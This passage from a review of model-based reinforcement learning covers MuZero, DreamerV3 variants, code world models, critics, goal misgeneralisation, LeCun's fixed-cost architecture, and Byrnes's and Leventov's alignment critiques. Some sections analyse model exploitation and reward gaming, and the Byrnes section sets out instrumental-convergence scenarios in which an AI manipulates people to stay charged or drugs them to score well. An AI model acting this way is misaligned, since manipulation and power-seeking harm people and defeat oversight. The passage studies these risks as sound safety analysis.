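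A sensible agent would never choose many of those sequences, so a third test used policies that the agent learned during training. The team used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later. Such errors make it hard for an agent to find a better policy by planning. The differences in accuracy were smaller in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

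He and colleagues then let the agents plan with the critic removed from the search. They estimated the value of each state by playing random actions inside the model. They also compared a search guided by the policy prior with a "free" search that started with no preference among actions. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

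Planning with the policy prior restored and enough simulations beat the actor alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout it never beat the actor. The prior normally saves time by directing the search to promising actions. It also helped here because the model's predictions are most accurate for the actions the prior favours. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, searches guided by the prior stayed closer to the actor's usual behaviour and had smaller value errors than searches without it.

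The planning test was harsh because it ran random play for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, using a model trained to look 10 steps ahead. MuZero's normal search uses its critic to avoid such long simulations. With the critic in place, planning clearly outperformed the actor throughout training. MuZero also used both the critic and the policy prior when it achieved strong results in Go with long searches. So the experiments are good evidence that MuZero's model can't serve as a simulator on its own, but weaker evidence that it contributes little to MuZero's play. He et al. speculate that the model's main contribution may be a better internal representation for the actor and critic. They limit their conclusions to MuZero, excluding agents with additional losses.

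### Predicting latent states without images

A world model can be trained to predict the encoder's output for the next image, rather than the image's pixels or only the reward. The latent state can then leave out a detail such as a flickering lamp, since encoding it doesn't help to predict anything. This training can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives the same output for every image, which makes the predictions perfect but the latent state useless.

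Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, made this change to DreamerV3. They removed the image-reconstruction loss and split the encoder in two. The first half turns each image x_t into a vector u_t without using the memory, and the second half computes the code z_t from u_t and the memory. A new predictor estimates the next vector from the next memory state, with the loss:

L_CDP = −cos(sg(u_{t+1}), û_{t+1})

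The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The stop-gradient prevents training from lowering the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. To further reduce the risk of collapse, the predictors learn faster than the encoder, so they stay close to their best performance as the encoder changes.

The test environment was Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% over seven runs, compared with a published 14.5% for DreamerV3, but the difference could easily be due to chance. DreamerV3 collected more total reward (11.7 compared with 9.8), so the two agents performed roughly equally well.

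When Hauri and Zenke removed the latent-prediction loss, the score fell to 3.2%. This left DreamerV3 without reconstruction, so the result matches the collapse of DreamerV2 without image gradients. Removing the L_dyn and L_rep terms instead gave 6.3%. Stopping only the reward gradients gave 12.7%, a moderate drop. Perhaps the reward signal matters more when the model doesn't reconstruct images, but testing that would require stopping the reward gradients in DreamerV3 on Crafter as well.

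MuDreamer, another variant without reconstruction, predicts values and the agent's actions. It did about as well as Dreamer on Atari and on simulated robots, and better when the robots moved in front of natural video backgrounds. In Crafter it scored only 7.3%, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to how little the agent's actions reveal there. The best target seems to depend on what there is to predict in the environment.

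### A world model without task gradients

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) separated the world model further from the goal. During pretraining, the agents explored for rewards they generated themselves, such as a bonus for surprising outcomes. Stop-gradients kept both these rewards and the task's rewards from changing the world model directly. A separate reward predictor learned the task's rewards from the recorded data, which the agents had collected without pursuing the task. A new actor and critic then learned the task inside the world model.

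On 25 simulated control tasks with direct readings of the body's position and movement, many of the 24 exploration methods matched an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. World models also transferred between goals, so agents that had explored only in an environment built for standing could learn to walk and run inside the same model nearly as well as agents trained for those tasks.

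In a second experiment, Keller and colleagues allowed some practice on the task. They kept the world model and the recorded data, replaced the actor, critic and reward predictor, and let gradients from the task update the world model. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But pretraining had already taken 5 million steps, so it is worthwhile only if experience without a task is easy to collect or can be used for several tasks.

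The comparison also covered three training targets. Reconstructing observations generally gave the best results before any practice on the task, especially when the observations were images. A method that matches the latent state to the encoder's output transferred well between standing, walking and running when the agent had direct body readings. The versions also differed in their extra networks and loss weights, so the training target may not explain all of the difference in results.

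Even this world model depends partly on goals. It learns to predict when an episode ends, and an ending often marks failure at the task. The exploration bonus also influences the model's training data, as it does in M3.

### World models written as code

For board games, engineers can code the rules directly instead of training a world model, and a language model can now do some of that work. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) recorded an agent playing a few games with random moves. They gave a language model the records and a description of the rules, and it wrote a Python program that simulates the game. Each recorded move was used to test whether the program gave the same next state, observations, rewards and legal moves. The language model used error messages from failed tests to revise the program until it passed every test or the budget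 ran out. A search procedure then used the program to choose moves.

This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in 9 of 10 games. Four of the games were new, so they could not have been in Gemini's training data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result using one language model both to write the program for search and to play directly. In Connect Four, search with the program beat direct play by 29 games to 1.

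In a world model written as code, a programmer can inspect what every state means, and the goal is defined separately. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) specifies separate functions for applying an action, listing legal actions, producing observations and returning rewards. A programmer could reverse the goal of a game, so that the usual loser wins, by editing only the reward function, as long as the search does not depend on a critic trained for the old goal.

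A program can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Lehrach and colleagues' tests come from random play, so they may miss a rule that matters only in positions random players rarely reach. A strong search could steer the game into those positions. MuZero's model was similarly least accurate for actions its agent rarely took, but a person can find and correct the faulty line in a program.

A program is harder to check when the game has hidden information, such as the cards a poker player never sees. For these games, Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second function that guesses a full history of the game from one player's observations. If the recorded games include the hidden cards, the tests can compare the program's states with the real ones. Otherwise, the tests can only check that running the guessed history through the program reproduces what the player saw. A program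 could then pass every test while being wrong about what was hidden, although the written rules limit how wrong it can be.

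## The reward function and the critic that learns from it

A programmer can rewrite a game's reward function in a minute, but the agent's critic and actor still reflect the old rewards. The agent may keep pursuing the old goal until the actor and critic have learned from the new rewards. How long it does so depends partly on where the reward comes from.

### Three sources of reward

In most simulated tasks, engineers write the reward as a short formula that reads the simulator's state. Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, trained simulated robots with names such as Ant and Swimmer on a reward of this form:

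reward = forward term − control cost − contact cost + survival bonus

A robot therefore received more reward for moving fast with small actions. In the same paper's maze task, the reward was −0.1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. A formula like this can use exact values from the simulator, such as a robot's speed.

DreamerV3 relies on a learned reward predictor for imagined sequences because they have no simulator state from which a formula could compute the reward. It trains this predictor on rewards the agent received in the real environment.

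Engineers could also build the reward into the agent. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a fixed module that computes how uncomfortable the agent's present situation is. The agent tries to keep this number low over the long run. LeCun calls the number a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, quotes his remark that in most reinforcement learning the environment gives the agent its reward.

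| Source of reward | What it reads | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula in the environment | the simulator's exact state | No |
| Learned reward predictor | latent states | Yes |
| Hard-wired module in the agent | latent states, current or predicted | No |

### What an agent trained in imagination maximises

DreamerV3's actor learns from sequences that the world model generates, so it learns to maximise predicted rewards. The original reward function affects the actor only indirectly, through the recorded rewards used to train the predictor.

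A small error in the predictor can change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the predictor for the five-cell corridor is right everywhere except that it gives 0.2 for entering cell 3, where the true reward is 0. From cell 4, stepping right collects a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 collects a predicted 0.2 on every second move:

0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.81² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05

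Training in imagination would therefore favour going back and forth, which earns nothing in the real corridor. Any error above 0.19 has this effect. This is model exploitation, in which an actor scores well in imagination because of the model's errors.

Real experience can correct the mistake. If the agent goes back and forth in the real corridor, it records a reward of 0 each time it enters cell 3, and the predictor learns from those records. An error in a state the agent rarely visits can last much longer.

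Hafner and colleagues train DreamerV3's critic mainly on imagined sequences. For environments where rewards are hard to predict, they add a second loss, with a weight of 0.3, on recorded sequences and the real rewards in them. They also set the output weights of the critic and the reward predictor to zero at the start, because networks with random weights can predict large rewards that don't exist, which delays learning.

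### How the critic learns

The usual method for training a critic is temporal-difference learning. After each move, it changes the critic's estimate for the previous state:

v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

Here s is the state before the move, s′ is the state after it, r is the reward for the move, and v(s) is the critic's estimate for s. The discount γ is 0.9 in the corridor. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, and the learning rate α determines how much of it each update corrects. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate. If s′ ends the episode, v(s′) counts as zero. With α = 0.1, this rule raised a half-trained critic's estimate for cell 3 from 0.5 to 0.54 in the earlier example.

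A neural network does not store a separate value for each state, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. Zhang and colleagues train their critic with the loss (R − v(s))², where R is the target r + γv(s′).

The target contains one of the critic's own estimates, so a reward can be slow to affect the estimates for earlier cells. Suppose a new critic outputs 0 for every cell, and the agent walks from cell 2 to cell 5. If the critic updates after each move, only the estimate for cell 4 changes, because the moves from cells 2 and 3 earned no reward and led to cells with an estimate of 0.

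The lambda-return carries the news back faster by mixing the critic's estimates with the rewards that came later in the sequence:

R_t = r_{t+1} + γc_{t+1}[(1 − λ)v(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}]

R_t is the target for the state at step t, and r_{t+1} is the reward for the move from s_t to s_{t+1}. The flag c_{t+1} is 1 if the episode continues after that move and 0 if it ends. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the critic's estimate for s_{t+1} and the next target, R_{t+1}. The targets are calculated backwards from the end of the sequence. If the sequence stops before the episode does, the critic's estimate for the final state serves as the last R.

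For the walk from cell 2 to cell 5 with the new critic, the targets are:

| State | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.81 |

The formula gives the one-step target again when λ = 0 and the actual return from this walk when λ = 1. That return is correct for every cell here because the agent took the best route. If the walk had included a bad move or a chance event, the return would be a poor guide to what usually happens. In imagination, a high λ also adds up the errors in many predicted rewards, while a low λ makes the target depend more on the critic, which may be wrong.

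DreamerV3 computes lambda-returns over sequences of 16 steps, with a discount of 0.997. If a task gave the same reward at every step forever, those 16 steps would account for less than 5% of the return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. Because the critic's targets depend so heavily on its own outputs, Hafner and colleagues stabilise it by also training it towards the outputs of a copy whose weights are a slowly changing average of the critic's past weights.

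### Moving the reward

In the earlier example, engineers moved the corridor's reward from cell 5 to cell 1 and kept the old critic. The agent found the new reward with a two-step search, but with a one-step search it moved back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

That assumed the critic had stopped learning. If it keeps learning, it gradually corrects the mistake. Each step left from cell 4 has a reward of 0 and leads to cell 3, so the target for cell 4 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is less than its estimate of 1. As the estimate for cell 4 falls, so does the one for cell 3. With α = 0.1, the agent makes 16 round trips between cells 3 and 4 before its estimate for cell 4 drops to about 0.805, just below the 0.81 for cell 2. It then goes left and finds the reward. The old critic's estimates have added 32 moves to a two-step trip.

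This agent at least has the new reward function. A learned reward predictor would still predict a reward of 1 for cell 5 until the agent went there and received nothing. It would also predict 0 for cell 1, so the agent would have no reason to go there except to explore.

The other parts therefore keep the goals they have learned when the reward function is replaced. In a short corridor, a slightly deeper search is enough to compensate, but in a task like DreamerV3's, where 16 steps cover so little of the return, the critic has to relearn.

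### Keeping what the agent knows about its surroundings

Zhang and colleagues built an agent that can learn a new reward without starting from scratch. One module contains an encoder, a decoder, a world model and an inverse model, which infers the action from two successive latent states. They trained this module on 100,000 samples of random movement, without rewards. A second module, which they call the reward module, contains the actor and the critic but no reward function.

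To test a change of reward, they reversed the sign of the robots' reward formula, kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the actor and the critic. They compared this with A3C, a model-free actor-critic method, which either continued from its training on the old task or started from scratch. The scores below still use the original formula, so a lower score is better.

| Robot | Fixed encoder, new actor and critic | A3C continued from the old task | A3C from scratch |
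|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |

The fixed encoder was clearly still useful after the reversal, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because A3C was already weak on the original Ant task, where it scored 24.3 compared with 508 for the agent with the pretrained encoder. Much of the later gap may therefore come from better latent states in general, rather than from an advantage specific to changing the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that the reversed task involves more than moving the other way. Reversing the formula also turned the control and contact costs into bonuses, so a robot could lower its score by wasting effort as well as by moving backwards.

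In the maze, the agent also used the world model for search. The walls stayed in place, but the goal moved to a new position in a familiar room in one task and to a room that had never held the goal in the other. With the pretrained modules and a three-step search, the agent learned both tasks much faster than A3C. The search still used the critic to compare paths, so the agent had to learn the value of each position for each new goal.

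### An actor and a critic with different goals

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when nobody changes the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and everything else gave 0. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

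They then looked at the critic separately, averaging its estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

If the critic valued the wall, an actor with the same goal would stop there. The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor shared that goal. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. They interpreted this to mean that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, even though the reward was for the coin.

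This may have happened because of how the training levels were designed. The coin stood beside the wall and collecting it ended the episode, so the actor never had to decide what to do after reaching the wall. Moving right, going to the wall and getting the coin all led to the same reward. The actor and the critic shared a large image-processing network and had separate layers only on top of it, but learning from the same features did not give them the same goal.

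Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's behaviour with phrases such as "move right", but other descriptions might fit. They also compared the actor and the critic in only one game. Even so, the actor's behaviour at the permeable wall is clearly inconsistent with the critic's estimates. They point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

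In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A critic is supposed to value things that lead to reward, and this result suggests how it can keep valuing them when they no longer do.

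Goal generalisation improved sharply when just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that saw the coin only at the right-hand end in its original training. Its test was easier than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect, because the agent continued to learn in the changed levels, though without rewards.

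### LeCun's hard-wired cost

LeCun's proposal puts the agent's basic goals in a part that training cannot change. The agent has a perception module, which estimates the state of the world, a world model, an actor that looks for good action sequences, and a short-term memory. It also has a cost module, made up of a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which gives one number for the agent's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. In slides from a talk in the same year, LeCun (2022) describes the trainable part as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning. He compares the intrinsic cost to pain or hunger, and the critic's predictions to emotions such as fear, which anticipate an outcome.

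For a robot, the intrinsic cost might rise with physical overload, dangerous heat or a low battery. It might fall when the robot stands up, meets something new, spends time with people or receives praise. LeCun also suggests terms that make human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant for the robot. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour as a source of discomfort.

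Another module, the configurator, takes inputs from all the others and configures them for the task at hand, according to lecture notes from Rose-Hulman (2024). It may also adjust the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times.

LeCun argues that this agent would be steerable because of how it chooses actions. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divides the agent's objective into a task objective, which measures the distance from a goal, and immutable guardrail objectives, which are meant to ensure safety. The agent looks for the action sequence that minimises them all, so people could give it a new task while the guardrails continued to affect every plan. LeCun thinks the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed because learning could otherwise cause the agent's behaviour to collapse or drift in a bad direction. At Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that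 are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he argued similarly for built-in guardrails in another talk.

A fixed guardrail can still fail if its weight is too low. Suppose the corridor's reward is in cell 5, and engineers add a penalty of 0.5 for entering cell 4. If the agent adds up the terms, walking right from cell 3 scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, while staying out of cell 4 scores 0 at best, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. With a penalty of 1, the same walk scores −0.1, and the agent stays out. The configurator raises a similar problem, because the fixed code gives less protection if another module can change each term's weight.

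### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun has left out the hardest part, which is working out what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves this problem. LeCun's paper has a few phrases about praise, joy and company, but no detailed argument that a cost based on them would work.

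Byrnes first considers hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun lists as possible components. A capable AI that tries to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it. It might manipulate them or arrange to charge itself without asking. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain control, since people might hurt the AI or give it nothing new to do. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make it useful to stay in operation and gain power.

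Byrnes argues that removing those three drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the AI to learn at all, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives an AI reasons to seek resources. People have the same drives and can still be good colleagues, but he attributes this to other drives that people usually have, including kindness for its own sake. He points to sociopaths as people who feel hunger and pain but do not return kindness.

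The social terms in the cost module would therefore have to produce something like kindness, and Byrnes tries to guess how LeCun would build them. People might watch video the robot recorded and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict a combined score from any frame. Engineers would then freeze its weights and put it in the cost module.

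An AI could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they felt joy and praised the AI. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the AI not to do this, though he does not claim that it necessarily would. Two learned parts have to work in situations far from their training data. The frozen network has to give sensible scores to scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic has to predict how plans unlike any the agent has tried would score.

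Planning makes both problems worse because it favours whatever scores best, including plans that score well only because of an error. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people and finds that certain textures produce absurdly high scores. The corridor's predictor had the same weakness on a small scale, since one wrong value made going back and forth look better than reaching the reward. CoinRun offers some experimental support for Byrnes's worry about the critic, because a critic trained there on the correct reward still valued the wall instead of the coin.

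The network that rates videos is Byrnes's guess, and he invites LeCun to correct him. The heroin example is a strong objection to that version, but it doesn't prove that every fixed cost would fail. The broader argument doesn't depend on the guess. LeCun says the design of the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, so a case for the agent's safety needs a specific design for that cost.

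Byrnes also anticipates the defence that LeCun's is a vision paper that only sketches each module. He compares the project to using bioengineering to create a new intelligent species. He thinks the creators should settle whether such a species would care about people before they continue, and that a proposal's being early does not excuse vagueness on this question.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

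Byrnes bases his own modular picture on the brain. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a learning subsystem whose outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem that the genome specifies and that does not learn from scratch.

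The steering subsystem sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a person may have fairly similar learning algorithms, but in Byrnes's simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards high social status. The steering subsystem can also trigger actions directly. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and makes the mouse run away.

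This resembles LeCun's division between a fixed intrinsic cost and trainable parts, but he compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem.

Byrnes sorts what a steering subsystem could contain into three categories. The first is whatever general intelligence requires, which may include curiosity. The second is the remaining human drives, such as those behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third is anything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects future AI to have the first and third kinds by default, but to have the second only if someone discovers how human social drives work and persuades developers to include them. The third category also includes a drive to do what a human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says no one knows how to build it.

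His account of the brain is a theory, and parts of it are open to dispute. The engineering problem he identifies would remain even if he were wrong about the anatomy.

### A fixed cost that reads changing latent states

Byrnes argues that the genome could not connect a mouse's flight response to its visual cortex. The cortex learns from scratch, so the genome cannot determine in advance which neurons, if any, will come to represent an expanding dark shape overhead. He thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a fixed brainstem structure. He would give an AI two sensory systems for the same reason.

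LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model. If these are learned networks, further training could change what their outputs represent, which is the same problem Ha and Schmidhuber's controller has when its encoder is retrained. Engineers could retrain the controller, but the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed. For example, a cost that depends on a number tracking a person's pain could end up penalising something else after the networks are trained further, even though its own code hasn't changed.

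Freezing the encoder would keep the meanings of latent states stable, but it would also stop the agent from learning new ways to represent what it sees. A separate sensor works well for some costs, as with a battery gauge, whose reading doesn't depend on any latent state, but there is no equally simple gauge for human distress.

Even a perfect battery gauge measures only the present charge, but planning requires the cost of situations that haven't happened yet. The agent would have to predict the gauge's reading from imagined latent states, which requires a learned predictor much like DreamerV3's. The cost itself would remain immutable, but the agent would choose its plans using a learned estimate of it, which could be wrong in the same ways as before.

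### Leventov's modified design

Byrnes worried that an AI with both selfish and social drives would be torn between them. Roman Leventov replied in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), where H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture. He thinks the conflict might be useful, because a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

His main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which could be part of the critic or a separate module. It records how much of each plan's appeal comes from social costs and how much from instrumental ones, such as saving power or gaining resources. The normal balance depends on the kind of plan. When a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, instrumental costs would usually dominate its plan for the detailed movements, but its plan for the whole day should depend mainly on whether people end the day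 happy. If a plan is unusually instrumental for its context, or the context is completely new, the controller makes the agent think again at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

The Altruism Controller would help only if the social costs measured the right things. In Byrnes's heroin example, the plan is attractive because it scores well on joy and praise, so a check on the balance of costs would classify it as highly social. The check for new contexts might flag the plan, but the agent would then have to reconsider it using the same faulty scores.

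Leventov acknowledges that the controller offers no firm guarantee, because it could fail or the robot could tamper with it. He points out that other practical approaches, such as training on human feedback, are not provably safe either.

To handle unfamiliar situations, he suggests adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in a field such as ethics, psychology or physics. He sees serious obstacles here too, because people disagree about those standards and he is unsure whether a network could learn an abstract discipline from examples. He thinks LeCun's design could work, but only after an enormous amount of new science.

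A commenter replied that even if only one person's standards counted, it would still be unclear what code to write. Leventov answered with a second post about training such an agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model.

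## The actor and the search procedure

Search takes longer than a trained actor to choose an action, but it can catch the actor's mistakes before the agent acts on them. AlphaZero also uses the search results to train the actor.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of a world model. An agent can run the model to choose its next action, which is called decision-time planning, or to train the actor, which is called background planning. DreamerV3, like Dyna, only plans in the background. During play, its actor picks each action from the current latent state without looking ahead, so it spends no more computation on hard decisions than on easy ones. Hamrick and colleagues note that such agents, like model-free ones, tend to fail in situations unlike their training. Decision-time planning adapts faster,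 but on its own it may be too short-sighted for games like Go or tasks with rare rewards.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts as a single point, the root, which stands for the current state. Each action leads along a branch to another state, and the search stores three numbers for each branch: the visit count N, the average value Q of the simulations that went that way, and the policy prior P. One simulation has three stages, which Schrittwieser and colleagues describe for MuZero:

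1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the action with the highest selection score at each state, until it reaches an action it has not tried.
2. Expansion: the world model computes the reward and the next state for that action. The critic estimates the new state's value, the actor gives a prior for each action from there, and the search adds the state to the tree.
3. Backup: the search goes back along the path and updates N and Q for every action on it, using the discounted rewards and the critic's estimate.

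Suppose a simulation in the five-cell corridor starts in cell 2 and takes two steps right to cell 4, where the critic outputs 1. There are no rewards on the way, so the backup includes 0.9 in the average for stepping right from cell 3 and 0.81 in the average for stepping right from cell 2.

The selection score has one term for how good an action has looked so far and one for how much it deserves another try:

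score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total covers all actions from the same state, and MuZero uses c = 1.25. Suppose a state has three possible actions, with 16 visits between them:

| Action | Q | Prior | Visits | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.25 × 0.1 × 4 / 11 = 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.25 × 0.7 × 4 / 6 = 0.58 | 0.98 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

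A has the highest average, but the next simulation tries B because the actor gave B a high prior and the search has visited it only five times. If B then keeps returning 0.1, its average falls and its visit count rises, so both terms of its score shrink. After six such simulations, B scores 0.578 and the search moves to C, which now scores 0.586 even though its only visit returned 0.

A low prior can keep the search from trying a good move. MuZero's full formula adds a logarithmic term to c, which is negligible at low visit counts and grows over thousands of visits. Even with that term, an untried action with a prior of 0.001 and a starting Q of 0 would not reach a score of 0.5 until the other actions had received about 43,000 visits.

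In a two-player game, the search also has to predict the opponent's moves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that AlphaZero uses its own network for this, with the roles reversed. The search therefore assumes that the opponent plays much like AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the next position, the legal moves, and whether the game has ended. MuZero gets the legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the actor having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. Its search can continue past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there.

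### How the search trains the actor

When the simulations are over, AlphaZero chooses its move by the visit counts at the root. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning them into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited action. If the search above had stopped at 10, 5 and 1 visits, a temperature of 1 would give probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. A temperature of 0.25 would raise A's probability to about 0.94. On Atari, MuZero used a temperature of 1 for the first half of training, then 0.5, then 0.25, so that it explored less as it improved. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

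These probabilities are also the actor's training target. In the example, the actor gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, while the search at temperature 1 gave 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. The actor's term in AlphaZero's loss, −Σ π(a) log p(a), is 1.65. It would be 0.83 if the actor's probabilities matched the search's, so training raises the probability of A and lowers the other two. The next search from a similar position starts with a better prior and wastes fewer simulations on B.

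Silver and colleagues built AlphaZero's whole training loop on this:

1. The latest network plays both sides of a game, with a search of 800 simulations before every move.
2. The program records each position with the search's probabilities, and adds the result when the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network on batches of 4,096 recorded positions. The actor moves towards the search's probabilities and the critic towards the game's result.
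4. The updated network plays the next games.

The loop starts from random weights. To keep the actor's early biases from becoming permanent, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so the search sometimes examines moves to which the actor gives low probability. For chess, the program played 44 million games in nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce training data by search and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

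The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that "search improves training targets, and training improves future search". A version of MuZero learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. The new results serve as the actor's targets in 80% of its updates. Small searches can also work. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned to play well with just six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

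According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a program that plays only against its current self may also overfit. It gets little practice against styles of play that it would never choose.

### Searching over continuous actions

A search tree can have a branch for each action in chess, but not for a robot arm, which can move any distance in any direction. The cross-entropy method handles such actions by drawing many action sequences from a bell curve, running each through the world model, keeping the best few, and fitting a new bell curve to them. After several rounds, the average of the final curve becomes the plan.

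Suppose an arm has to move 1.0 units along a line. The first curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, produces the candidates −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. Of these, 0.9 and 1.5 end closest to the target. A curve fitted to these two has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the next candidates will fall mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. The method needs only a world model and a way to score the outcome, without an actor or gradients.

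In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, used search to control real robot arms. Their system, V-JEPA 2-AC, implements part of LeCun's proposal. It has a perception module, a world model and a fixed cost that the agent minimises by search. They first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, training it to predict the latent states of hidden patches from the visible ones.

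They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels. The predictor learned to output the latent state of the next image from the current image's latent state, the arm's position and a movement. They added a second loss term for predictions two steps ahead to reduce compounding errors.

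To give the robot a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimise a hand-written distance:

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P is the predictor's final latent state after actions a₁ to a_T, starting from arm position s and latent state z. The encoder computes z_goal from the goal image, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between P and z_goal. The distance is computed from learned latent states, as LeCun's intrinsic cost would be, and freezing the encoder keeps what those states represent from changing.

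In the robot tests the planner looked only one step ahead. It refined 800 candidates over ten rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. The arm then made the move, the camera took a new picture, and the planner started again. Assran and colleagues tested it in two labs that contributed nothing to the training data, and compared it with Octo, an actor trained to imitate demonstrations. The success rates are averages over the two labs, with ten trials of each task:

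| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
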